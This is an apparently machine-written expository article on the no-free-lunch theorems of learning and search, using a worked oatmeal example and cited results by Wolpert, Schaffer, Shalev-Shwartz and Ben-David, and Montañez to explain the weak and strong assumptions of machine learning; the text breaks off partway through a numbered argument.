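# Why some learning algorithms do better than others in practice: non-uniform problem distributions and the weak and strong assumptions of machine learning

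## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove about learning?

Machine learning is the study of procedures that find a rule from examples, and the no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about the limits of such procedures. In the best-known version, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, all learning procedures have the same average performance on new cases when every possible problem is weighted equally. Yet people who use these procedures find some reliably better than others. The usual explanation has two parts, which Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost named in 2005. The weak assumption of machine learning is that some problems arise far more often than others, and the strong assumption is that practitioners know at least roughly which ones.

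### Problems, algorithms and bias

A *learning problem* is an unknown rule, the *target function*, that assigns a label to every possible case. The task is to guess the rule from a set of labelled examples, the *training set*. For a spam filter, the cases are all the e-mails that could arrive, the labels are "spam" and "not spam", and the training set is the messages that users have already marked. A *learning algorithm* is a procedure that turns a training set into a prediction for every case.

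The simplest spam filter memorises the training messages and blocks exact copies of those labelled as spam. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out that such a filter cannot label a message it has no copy of. A more useful filter picks out words that tend to occur in spam and looks for them in new mail. Wolpert measures success by *off-training-set error*, the share of wrong predictions on cases that were not among the training examples. Performance on the training examples does not count, so a filter gets no credit for memorising them. If there are ten possible messages outside the training set and the filter gets three of them wrong, its off-training-set error is 0.3.

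Many different rules can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere. An algorithm's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules to another. The textbook illustrates this with rats and pigeons. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoid food with a similar taste and smell. When experimenters replaced the nausea with an electric shock, the rats did not learn to avoid the food, even after repeated trials. Pigeons, by contrast, learned an accidental pattern. In B. F. Skinner's experiment, a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and each bird came to repeat the movement it happened to be making when food arrived. According to the textbook, the rats learn something true because their bias toward connecting food with sickness rules out most accidental patterns.

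A *prior* probability is the probability of something before seeing the data, and a *posterior* probability is its probability afterwards. Suppose a box holds nine ordinary coins and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin without looking. The prior probability that it is the two-headed coin is 1/10. The person then tosses the coin three times and gets three heads. This always happens with the two-headed coin and happens one time in eight with an ordinary coin, so the posterior probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or about 47%.

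In learning, target functions take the place of the coins. The prior is the *task distribution* P(f), which gives the probability that each possible learning problem arises. Given a training set d, the posterior P(f | d) is proportional to P(d | f) × P(f). The first factor is the probability of the data if f is the true rule, and the second is the probability of f before seeing the data. The *uniform distribution* is the task distribution that gives every possible target function the same probability.

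### A problem with eight cases

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use a small example adapted from Giraud-Carrier and Provost. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no attributes: whether it is hot, is bright in colour, and reeks. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or nasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions, one of which is the true one.

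Suppose the eater has tried six of the eight kinds and found all six nasty. This rules out 252 of the functions. The four that remain agree on the six bowls in the training set and differ on the other two, bowls 7 and 8. An algorithm has to predict both, so it can make one of four predictions. The table gives the off-training-set error of each prediction under each remaining function.

| Prediction | Truth: both nasty | Truth: only 8 tasty | Truth: only 7 tasty | Truth: both tasty | Average |
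|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nasty | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only 8 tasty | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only 7 tasty | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both tasty | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each row is right about both bowls under one function, right about one bowl under two functions, and wrong about both under one, so it averages 1/2. This is true even of "both nasty", which looks like the sensible answer after six nasty bowls. An algorithm that tosses a coin for each bowl mixes the four rows, so it also averages 1/2.

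The same holds before the eater has tasted anything. The six bowls could have turned out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, each of which leaves four possible functions. Every algorithm averages 1/2 over each group of four, so it also averages 1/2 over all 256 functions.

The same argument works for any number of unseen cases. With k unseen cases, 2ᵏ functions fit the training set. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those cases, the number of these functions that make exactly j predictions wrong is the number of ways to choose j cases from k. All algorithms therefore have the same distribution of errors across these functions, as well as the same average. Twenty yes/no attributes give 1,048,576 cases, and an algorithm trained on a million of them would still have an average error rate of 1/2 on the remaining 48,576.

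Surprisingly, an algorithm that calls all eight bowls tasty, contradicting the labels of the six it has data on, does no worse on average off the training set (bottom row of the table) than the algorithm in the top row. Off-training-set error excludes those six bowls, and the four remaining functions include every combination of labels for bowls 7 and 8, so getting the six right doesn't help an algorithm get the other two right. If all eight bowls counted, an algorithm that fits the data would average an error of 1/8 and the contradictory one 7/8, but that whole difference comes from the six bowls whose labels were already in the training set.

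In an early paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert proved in general terms that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a correlation between reproducing the training set and doing well outside it. On his account, anyone who fits a function to data and then trusts it on new data is relying on an assumption about the physical universe.

Under the uniform distribution, each of the 256 functions has prior probability 1/256. After six nasty bowls, each of the four remaining functions has posterior probability 1/4, and bowl 7 is tasty under two of them. The probability that bowl 7 is tasty is therefore 1/2, the same as before any bowl was tasted. The six bowls give no information about the seventh, and the same would be true however many bowls had been tasted. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal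 and Opposite Reaction?*, accept the arithmetic but object that an equally weighted average over all functions matters only in a uniformly random universe.

### The result of Wolpert and Schaffer

The general theorem extends the oatmeal table to any finite set of cases. Schaffer presented it in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994). It says that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert had circulated a version in 1992 and treated it at length in 1996. He credited the phrase "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

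Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the theorem for a finite number of possible cases, two labels, and a training set that leaves out at least one case. Each wrong label counts as 1 and each right one as 0, and only cases outside the training set are counted. Under a uniform distribution over learning problems, every learning algorithm then has an expected error of exactly 1/2. The labels may be partly random. For instance, a hot, bright, reeking bowl might be tasty 70% of the time, and the uniform distribution then ranges over all such percentages. In the original version, how often each case turns up also makes no difference, since only the labelling has to be uniform.

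In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) also says that for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected off-training-set error on "as many" target functions as B does. The quotation marks are his, and he offers the statement as a loose summary of the mathematics. The count has to give more weight to target functions where the difference in error is larger.

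Wolpert's most provocative example concerns cross-validation, a routine way to choose between algorithms. The user hides part of the training set, trains each candidate on the rest, scores it on the hidden part, repeats this with other parts hidden, and keeps the candidate with the lowest error. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the candidate with the highest error. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who choose from the same list of algorithms, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's whole procedure, including the choice of candidate, turns a training set into predictions for all cases, so it is itself a learning algorithm. The theorem therefore applies to both procedures, and neither scientist has an advantage when every target function has equal weight.

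Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that the equality holds when errors are scored by counting right and wrong labels, but fails for some other measures, such as squared error. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the algorithm can answer with any number from 0 to 1. A guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 1/2, while a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 1/4. An algorithm that always guesses 0.5 therefore does better on average than one that always guesses 0 or 1, without learning anything from the data. Wolpert also found that, even under such measures, an algorithm does no better on average than a randomised version of itself.

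The theorem also seems to clash with learning theory, the field that proves guarantees for algorithms. A typical guarantee is that if an algorithm chooses from a limited set of rules, and the chosen rule makes few mistakes on a large training set, it will probably make few mistakes in general. In his 1996 paper, Wolpert denied that this conclusion carries over to off-training-set error. He explained in his 2020 review that the usual guarantees hold the target function fixed and consider all the training sets it could have produced, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems hold the training set fixed and consider all the target functions that could have produced it. Wolpert thinks the usual guarantees condition on the wrong thing, because a user has one training set and does not know the target function. This is a version of the long dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, which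 the theorems alone do not settle.

### The textbook theorem

Many people who cite "the no-free-lunch theorem" have a different result in mind. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask whether there could be a universal learner, an algorithm with no prior knowledge that copes with any task. They prove that there is none. Their theorem concerns problems with two labels and a training set of m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible cases. For every learning algorithm A there is then a way of drawing labelled cases, a probability distribution D, such that:

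- some function f labels every case correctly, so the problem has a perfect solution;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the choice of training set, the predictions of A have an error of at least 1/8.

D is a distribution over cases within a single problem (how often each sort of bowl appears, and with what label). The theorem contains no distribution over tasks.

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the oatmeal table. The training examples are drawn with equal probability from 2m of the cases, which can be labelled in 2²ᵐ ways. At least m of these cases are always missing from the training set. For any missing case v, the labellings can be sorted into pairs that differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training set, so A makes the same prediction for v under both and is wrong under exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, then, A is wrong about v half the time. At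 least half of the 2m cases are missing, so the average error over all 2m cases is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore have an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the problem on which A fails. The figures 1/7 and 1/8 follow from the standard inequality that a quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of at least 1/4 must reach 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8) / (1 − 1/8) = 1/7.

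This proof uses a uniform average over labellings only to show that a bad labelling exists. It does not require problems to be equally likely in practice. But Wolpert and Schaffer's equality does depend on the equal weights, and it can fail with other weights.

Wolpert and Schaffer also differ from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David in measuring error only on cases outside the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count mistakes over all cases, so their theorem requires a small training set. It doesn't cover the oatmeal example, because an algorithm that memorised six of the eight bowls could never have an error above 1/4 when all bowls are equally common. With three training examples, the theorem would apply. The difference between the two measures shrinks when the training set is a tiny fraction of all possible cases. One of the textbook's exercises is to show that if there are at least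 k times as many cases as training examples, the bound on the expected error rises from 1/4 to 1/2 − 1/(2k). For k = 10 the bound is 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The textbook theorem also has a computer-checked proof. Hirata (2025), *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, proves it in Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step. The proof covers any learning algorithm, defined as a function from training data to a predictor, that meets a technical condition needed for the probabilities to be defined. It allows both finite and infinite sets of cases, and shows that the error exceeds 1/8, where the textbook shows that it is at least 1/8. Hirata followed the textbook's section on the theorem, so the formal proof concerns the failure of universal learners and not Wolpert's equality between algorithms.

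The theorem that every algorithm fails on some problem that another solves shows less than it may seem to. The other algorithm can be a trivial one that outputs f whatever the data are, which would be useless for anything else. The theorem also doesn't establish how common the failures are, so one algorithm might still beat another on every problem anyone will ever meet. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot on the prediction of infinite sequences in which, for each algorithm, a second one succeeds wherever the first does and in some further situations. Some algorithms in that setting are better than others, but none is best. Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem rules out such a ranking by average error, because all algorithms have the same average error under the uniform distribution.

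These results all show that learning requires bias. Any procedure that makes predictions from data has to favor some continuations of the data over others, and on some problems it favors the wrong ones.

### Hume's problem, and what happens in practice

Wolpert presents his theorems as a formal version of a worry that goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume. In a passage of 1739–40, quoted at the start of the textbook section *Limitations*, Hume wrote that even after many observations "we have no reason to draw any inference" about objects we have not experienced. His argument has two parts. Logic cannot show that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, because there is no contradiction in supposing that they will not. Experience cannot show it either, since arguing that such inferences will work because they have worked before is another inference of the same kind. Sterkenburg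 and Grünwald match the no-free-lunch theorems to the logical part alone. The theorems show that every algorithm does badly in some possible situations, so pure logic cannot prove that any algorithm must do well. But they are mathematical results about averages, and they do not establish that the appeal to experience is circular.

The no-free-lunch theorems are proven, but no working scientist chooses models by anti-cross-validation. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine one who would, and he concedes that target functions on which anti-cross-validation wins are hard to construct, even though his theorems guarantee that they exist. Researchers run contests that compare algorithms on hidden test data, and they treat the results as a guide to which algorithm to use.

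Wolpert saw no contradiction in this. In a passage of the 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he wrote that "no claim is being made" that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. He was concerned with what one can formally verify about an algorithm without assuming anything about the target functions. He thought that algorithms probably differ in practice because the real task distribution is not uniform. But he demanded that anyone who claims a formal justification for a favourite algorithm first show that the real distribution is one on which it does better than chance.

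## When does one learning algorithm beat another on average?

To meet Wolpert's demand, a user has to know which task distributions make algorithms differ in average performance at all. For a finite set of cases with yes/no labels, there is an exact condition with a short proof.

### The condition for a tie

When the choice of training cases is fixed and leaves out at least one case, all learning algorithms have the same expected off-training-set error if and only if each unseen case is equally likely to be a yes or a no, given any training labels that can occur.

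Let p be the probability, given the training labels, that an unseen case has the label yes. An algorithm that predicts yes for that case is wrong with probability 1 − p, and one that predicts no is wrong with probability p. The expected off-training-set error is the average of these error probabilities over the unseen cases. If p is 1/2 for every unseen case, this average is 1/2 for any algorithm.

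Now suppose p is not 1/2 somewhere. In the oatmeal example, with six of the eight kinds of bowl in the training set, bowl 7 might be tasty with probability 0.6 when the first six are nasty. Suppose two algorithms always agree, except that after six nasty bowls one predicts that bowl 7 is tasty and the other predicts that it is nasty. Their expected errors on that bowl are 0.4 and 0.6. Since there are two unseen bowls, their overall expected errors differ by 0.1 whenever the first six are nasty. The algorithms agree in every other situation, so nothing cancels this difference and their average errors differ.

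In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use the first half of this argument to prove the no-free-lunch theorem for any number of labels. With ten possible labels, as in recognizing handwritten digits, every algorithm is wrong nine times out of ten on average under the uniform distribution.

This condition is stronger than requiring that the training labels carry no information about the unseen ones. Suppose each bowl is tasty with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Tasting six of them then gives no information about the seventh, but an algorithm that always predicts "tasty" has an expected error of 0.3 and one that always predicts "nasty" has 0.7. The lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (Toussaint, 2024) point out that when labels are independent, no algorithm can predict better than the prior. But the prior may already favour one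 answer, so algorithms tie only if the data are uninformative and the prior is also fifty-fifty.

So far the training set has been fixed. The uniform distribution is the only one under which all algorithms tie on every training set. Suppose the training set contains seven of the eight bowls. Exactly two target functions fit any seven labels, one with the last bowl tasty and one with it nasty, and the algorithms all tie only if these two are equally probable. (If the seven labels can never occur, both functions have probability zero, so they are still equal.) Any two functions that differ on a single bowl must therefore be equally probable. Changing one label at a time can turn any of the 256 functions into any other, and the probability stays the same at every step, so all 256 are equally probable. The same argument works for any finite number of cases.

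Under any non-uniform distribution, therefore, some algorithm does better than another on some training set, but the better one may not be an algorithm anybody uses. Suppose that under some distribution "tasty" is the better prediction for bowl 8 after a particular set of seven labels. Swapping the probabilities of the two functions that fit those labels makes "nasty" the better prediction, and the new distribution is exactly as far from uniform as the old one. Wolpert makes the same point about search algorithms, arguing that we couldn't choose an algorithm just from a proof that the real distribution is non-uniform.

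### A non-uniform distribution that hardly helps

The difference between algorithms can also appear too late to be useful. Suppose the number of tasty kinds of bowl is always even, and all labellings with an even number are equally probable. This excludes 128 of the 256 functions, so the distribution is far from uniform.

After six nasty bowls, two functions remain possible, one where bowls 7 and 8 are both nasty and one where both are tasty. These are equally likely, so each bowl is tasty with probability 1/2, and all algorithms do equally well on average. If an odd number of the first six had been tasty, exactly one of the last two would have to be tasty, and each would again have probability 1/2. Knowing that the total number of tasty bowls is even therefore doesn't help an algorithm's designer at this stage.

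Once seven of the eight labels are known, the eighth is determined, because the number of positive labels must be even. An algorithm that uses this rule always predicts the eighth label correctly, and one that predicts the opposite is always wrong. With twenty attributes and 1,048,576 cases, the rule would still exclude half of all target functions, but it would not help an algorithm predict any label until the training set held all the cases but one.

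The tie after six bowls is only in average error. "Both nasty" is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong, while "only 8 tasty" always gets exactly one bowl right. Someone who needed both predictions to be correct would therefore prefer "both nasty". Under the uniform distribution this difference disappears, because each pair of predictions is fully correct with probability 1/4.

### Wolpert's inner-product formula

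If non-uniformity alone does not determine which algorithm is better, the answer must also depend on how the algorithm relates to the distribution. Wolpert expresses this relation as an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

The formula combines the posterior P(f | d) with a distribution that describes the learning algorithm, P(h | d), which gives the probability that the algorithm outputs the rule h when it receives the training set d. (A deterministic algorithm gives one rule probability 1.) If E(f, h) is the off-training-set error of h when f is the truth, then

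expected error = Σ P(f | d) × P(h | d) × E(f, h),

with the sum running over all pairs of f and h. Wolpert's version gives the probability of every possible error value, and this is its average.

In the oatmeal example after six nasty bowls, E(f, h) is the table of errors for the four remaining functions and the four possible predictions. Suppose the posterior is 0.7 for "both nasty" and 0.1 for each of the other three functions. The prediction "both nasty" then has an expected error of 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The expected error is 0.5 for each prediction with one tasty bowl and 0.8 for "both tasty". If the posterior is instead 1/4 for each function, all four expected errors are 0.5, which is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem.

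The posterior depends on the world and has nothing to do with the algorithm. P(h | d) depends on the algorithm and has nothing to do with the world. In Wolpert's terms, an algorithm generalises well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the posterior. For yes/no labels it is possible to say exactly what this means. If an unseen case is a yes with probability p, and the algorithm predicts yes with probability q, the expected error on that case is

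p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

When p is 1/2, the last term is zero, so q makes no difference. Otherwise the algorithm beats a coin toss if p and q are on the same side of 1/2, and does worse if they are on opposite sides.

The best algorithm always predicts the more probable label, rather than predicting each label with its posterior probability. If the posterior probability of yes is 0.7, always predicting yes gives an expected error of 0.3, while predicting yes 70% of the time gives 0.42. To reach the lowest possible error, an algorithm only has to put the probability of yes on the correct side of 1/2 for each unseen case. Its designer can therefore get the probabilities badly wrong and still get the best possible predictions, so alignment is easier to achieve than an accurate description of the task distribution.

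The formula holds for every distribution, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the posterior. Wolpert says designers should write down a distribution and work out the best algorithm for it, but in practice they rely on informal arguments. His example is the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and he presumes their algorithms are now aligned with the kinds of instance that interest them, although nobody has specified the distribution of those instances.

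### A small chance of a simple rule

A task distribution does not have to be orderly for a sensible algorithm to benefit. Suppose that with probability e the true rule about oatmeal is one of eight simple ones, all equally likely:

- a bowl is tasty exactly when it is hot, when it is bright, or when it reeks (three rules);
- a bowl is tasty exactly when it is not hot, not bright, or does not reek (three rules);
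- all bowls are tasty, or none are (two rules).

With probability 1 − e, the rule comes from the uniform distribution over all 256 functions.

The simple-rule learner looks for a simple rule that fits its six training labels and predicts with it. If none fits, it calls both unseen bowls nasty. Any two of the eight simple rules disagree on at least four kinds of bowl. The training set leaves out only two kinds, so any two rules disagree on at least two training bowls, and at most one rule can fit. When the true rule is one of the eight, the learner finds it and makes no mistakes. When the rule comes from the uniform distribution, the learner's average error is 1/2, as it is for every algorithm. Its expected error is therefore (1 − e)/2.

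The opposite learner finds the same simple rule and predicts the reverse of it. It is always wrong in the orderly part of the mixture and has an average error of 1/2 in the rest, so its expected error is e + (1 − e)/2 = (1 + e)/2. For e = 0.1, this is 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the original learner.

The gap looks small because the labels usually fit no simple rule. With e = 0.1, they fit one about 21% of the time. When they do, the simple-rule learner has an expected error of about 0.26 and its opposite about 0.74. The other 79% of the time, any prediction has an expected error of 1/2. Six nasty bowls fit the simple rule that no bowl is tasty, so bowl 7 is nasty with probability 0.74 under the mixture, compared with 0.5 under the uniform distribution.

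With more data, the orderly part can be very small. Suppose there are six attributes, which make 64 kinds of case and 14 simple rules (six attributes, six negations and two constants). Let e, the prior probability that a simple rule is at work, be one in a million. Suppose the training data label 40 of the cases, and all 40 labels fit one simple rule. That rule's prior probability was about one in 14 million, but a uniformly random function would match it on all 40 cases with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The odds in favour of the simple rule are now about 78,500 to 1, so its posterior probability is about 0.99999. The learner's expected error on the 24 remaining cases is about six in a million.

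Averaged over all tasks, the same learner has an expected error of 0.4999995. The average is poor because the mixture hardly ever produces labels in perfect order. But anyone who accepts the mixture and sees 40 labels in perfect order should be almost certain about the other 24, so the average alone is a misleading measure of how useful the learner is.

The calculation depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. The uniform part of the mixture gives each disorderly function almost no probability, so no single alternative to the simple rule has much weight. Suppose instead that the simple rule has a twin with the same prior probability, which agrees with it on the 40 training cases and reverses it on the other 24. The 40 labels fit both equally well, so the odds between them don't change, and the unseen cases are close to fifty-fifty again. If the twin were 100 times as probable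 as the rule to begin with, the opposite learner would be right about 99% of the time. A distribution favours the simple-rule learner only if it gives simple rules more weight than their twins, and the 40 training labels are no evidence of whether it does.

### Rao, Gordon and Spears on conservation

Schaffer's conservation law weights all functions equally. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, R. Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears proposed weighting each function by its probability instead, and called the result expected generalization performance. On a scale where coin tossing scores zero, the simple-rule learner scores +0.05 and its opposite −0.05 when e is 0.1. Rao and his co-authors found that expected performance is the same for all algorithms only when the distribution has certain symmetries, and they saw no reason to assume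 in advance that our universe has them.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, some non-uniform distributions also have the required symmetry, and Wolpert had also extended his theorems beyond uniform averages. Both results are consistent with the proof above, which assumes that algorithms tie on every training set and that every case has a definite label. In the even-number example, algorithms tie on all but the largest training sets. Algorithms can also tie under a non-uniform distribution when labels are partly random. Suppose each kind of bowl is tasty either 10% or 90% of the time, with equal probability and independently of the other kinds. This distribution over percentages is not uniform, but an unseen kind of bowl still has probability 1/2 of being tasty whatever the eater has tried, so all algorithms tie.

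Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the idea that nothing can be learned under a uniform distribution back to George Boole, who noticed in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws have no bearing on future ones. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who argues that people who adopt such a distribution are strongly biased, because they are certain from the start that the world is irregular. Treating all functions alike does imply very definite beliefs about large groups of cases. With 1,000 unseen cases, for example, the uniform distribution gives a probability of less than one in a billion that 600 or more are yeses.

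This weakens the no-free-lunch theorem as a description of practice, but it doesn't establish the true distribution. Rao, Gordon and Spears conjectured that the world has strong regularities, but thought that only time and further tests of physical theories would yield a reasonable estimate of that distribution.

### Why search is different

Much of the literature on no free lunch concerns optimisation (also called search), and its results do not transfer directly to learning. A search algorithm checks the value of one case and then selects the next case to check, aiming to find a good value quickly. An eater who wants a tasty bowl and doesn't care about predicting the others has a search problem. Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over functions, provided they never check the same case twice.

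Search algorithms also tie on average under many non-uniform distributions. Suppose exactly one of four cases is a yes, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Whatever order a searcher checks them in, it finds the yes on the first, second, third or fourth look with probability 1/4 each, so the average is always 2.5 looks. Igel gives the general formula in *No Free Lunch Theorems*. If n of N cases are yeses and all arrangements are equally likely, finding the first yes takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) looks on average.

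Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms tie on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if you take any function in the set and shuffle which case gets which value, the result is also in the set. The four functions with a single yes satisfy this condition. Igel adds one function in which the first two cases are yeses, but leaves out the other functions with two yeses. The first case is then a yes under two of the five functions and the last case under only one, so a searcher who starts with the first case has an advantage over one who starts with the last.

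Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to unequal probabilities. All search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that take each value the same number of times are equally probable. With yes/no values, this means a function's probability may depend only on how many yeses it has, not on where they are.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result*, states that all search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if, whatever the searcher has already seen, all unseen cases have the same probability distribution over values. When this condition holds, the choice of where to look next cannot affect the chances of finding any given value. Repeating this argument at every step shows that the whole sequence of values has the same probabilities for all algorithms. When the condition fails, two algorithms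 can look at the same cases first and then choose unseen cases with different distributions, which gives one of them an advantage under some measure of performance.

Streeter thinks interesting problems rarely meet this condition. In his example, a searcher takes 1,000 samples from each of two regions, and the average values are 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Under the condition, the searcher would have to treat this as a coincidence and expect no difference between the next two samples.

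Streeter's condition for search compares unseen cases with one another, while a tie in learning requires each unseen case to be equally likely to have either value. The difference matters because a searcher chooses a case and has to accept its value, while a learner predicts the value. For example, suppose the number of tasty kinds of bowl is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, and all arrangements with the same number are equally likely. This distribution meets Igel and Toussaint's condition, so all search algorithms tie. After six nasty bowls, each of the other two is tasty with probability 1/8, so an eater looking for a tasty one has no reason to prefer either.

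Search algorithms tie under this distribution, but one learning algorithm can do much better than another. If s of the six training bowls were tasty, each unseen bowl is tasty with probability (s + 1)/8. After six nasty bowls, an algorithm that predicts the more common training label has an expected error of 1/8, while one that predicts the less common label has an expected error of 7/8. Averaged over all the ways the six bowls could turn out, their errors are 2/7 and 5/7, or about 0.29 and 0.71.

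Lattimore and Hutter warn that some non-uniform distributions leave all classification algorithms tied, and they cite Schumacher, Vose and Whitley in support. They are right about particular training sets, as the even-number example shows. But the result they cite is about optimisation, and the kind of symmetry it requires does not by itself produce a tie in learning.

Toussaint summarises the condition for search algorithms to tie as independence, meaning that the value of one case reveals nothing about another. Independence is enough for a tie if every case also has the same chances, but it is not necessary. In the example with one yes among four cases, the search algorithms still tie even though finding the yes reveals all the other values.

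The theorems for search also leave out some practical differences. Igel points out that they count how many new cases an algorithm looks at but not the time it spends deciding where to look. They also assume that an algorithm never revisits a case, though many evolutionary algorithms do. A designer can prevent this by storing every case already visited, which takes memory. Wolpert notes that even when two algorithms tie on average, one may beat the other by a certain margin on some functions without ever losing by that margin. He speculates that such asymmetries might eventually help explain why people prefer cross-validation to its opposite, but nobody has shown that they do.

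### How many problems can suit one algorithm?

An algorithm with an average of 1/2 might, for example, do slightly better than chance on most problems and very badly on a few. In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) asked how large a share of problems an algorithm can do very well on.

A search algorithm looking for one hidden target gives each element of the search space some probability of being checked next, and these probabilities add up to 1. At most two elements can therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more, however large the space is. If the target is any other element, the algorithm has less than a 1/2 chance of finding it on the next look.

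Montañez's theorem covers any number of targets. Let p be the chance that a uniformly random look hits a target. A fixed algorithm can have an average chance of success per look of q or more on at most a fraction p/q of problems. Averaged over all possible positions of the targets, its chance of success is exactly p, because moving the targets around uniformly cancels any preference it has. A quantity that is never negative and averages p can reach q in at most a fraction p/q of cases. With ten targets among a million elements, p is 1/100,000, so an algorithm can average at least a 50% chance of success per look on no more than one problem in 50,000. Montañez also states the result in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. An algorithm can gain at least b bits over random search on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of problems, so it can do about a thousand times better than random search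 on at most about one problem in a thousand.

He treats learning as a search through possible rules, where the targets are the rules that predict well enough. Suppose there are 100 unseen cases and the user wants at least 90 correct predictions. Whatever an algorithm predicts, only about 1.5 in 10¹⁷ of the possible labellings agree with it on 90 or more cases. Any given algorithm therefore fails to reach 90% on almost every logically possible labelling, and choosing another algorithm would not change that.

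Montañez presents this as an answer to critics such as Rao, Gordon and Spears, because the share of favourable problems is small whatever the real-world distribution is. That is true, but the share counts every problem once, and the critics were concerned with how often problems arise. A tiny share of the possible problems can account for nearly all the actual ones. With six attributes, for example, the 14 simple rules are fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of the possible rules. If e were 0.99 in the mixture, 99% of the tasks would still come from those 14 rules, and the simple-rule learner would do very well.

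The same distinction affects his explanation of why researchers keep inventing algorithms. He suggests that they must either invent new ones or build flexible ones with many adjustable settings, because each fixed algorithm suits only a narrow set of problems. But how many algorithms people need depends on how varied their actual problems are, which we can't determine by counting possible problems.

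Another of Montañez's theorems puts an upper limit on an algorithm's expected chance of success. The limit rises with how much information the training data carry about the targets and how predictable the targets were before any data arrived. If both are low and the targets are rare, no algorithm can do well. High values make success possible but don't guarantee it, because a badly chosen algorithm can fail to use the information. Montañez accepts that an algorithm can expect a net gain over random search only if the true distribution of problems is biased towards those that suit it.

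## What are the weak and the strong assumption of machine learning?

Anyone who expects one algorithm to keep beating another must believe that real problems are of a kind that suits it. Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost split this belief into two claims in *Toward a Justification of Meta-learning*, a paper for a workshop at the 2005 International Conference on Machine Learning. The workshop was about metalearning, which uses results on earlier problems to decide which algorithm to use on new ones. If all algorithms are equal on average, metalearning seems to have nothing to find out, and the paper's subtitle was *Is the No Free Lunch Theorem a Show-stopper?*

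Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a weak and a strong assumption of machine learning. The weak one is that the process that presents us with learning problems "induces a non-uniform probability ...", so some problems arise more often than others. The strong one is that this distribution is "explicitly or implicitly known, at least to a useful approximation". Giraud-Carrier and Provost thought researchers generally accept the weak assumption without stating it.

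Neither assumption was entirely new. Wolpert had already used the weak assumption, without naming it, when he explained practical differences between algorithms by a non-uniform distribution of problems. Rao, Gordon and Spears left estimating that distribution to future physics, so the strong assumption was only a prospect for them. The 2005 wording, however, allows knowledge of the distribution to be implicit, so people might already have it.

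### What the probabilities refer to

The tutorial slides *Metalearning* (Giraud-Carrier, 2008) use Ω for the process that presents learning problems. This process includes nature and the people who decide which questions to ask and which attributes to record. Wolpert thought that someone who knew enough about physics, the boundary conditions of the universe and the resulting laws of human psychology could in principle calculate the distribution of problems exactly.

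He was treating the probabilities as physical chances. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that any such chances govern which learning problems arise. The probabilities could instead be someone's degrees of belief, but then the strong assumption becomes trivial because, as Wolpert put it, people "automatically know" their own beliefs.

P(f) can be read more modestly as the share of problems people meet that have target function f. If this counts only problems already met, the weak assumption is trivial, since a hundred problems can't be spread evenly over 256 functions. The shares are interesting only if they also hold, at least roughly, for problems nobody has met yet. Both assumptions are then factual claims that could be false.

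### From the theorem to practical success

The argument that runs from the theorem to the success of particular algorithms has six steps:

1. If every target function is equally probable, all algorithms have the same expected off-training-set error (the no-free-lunch theorem).
2. The process that presents learning problems makes some target functions more probable than others (the weak assumption).
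3. Some algorithms therefore have a lower expected error than others.
4. Researchers know the distribution, explicitly or implicitly, to a useful approximation (the strong assumption).
5. They use this knowledge when they design and choose algorithms.
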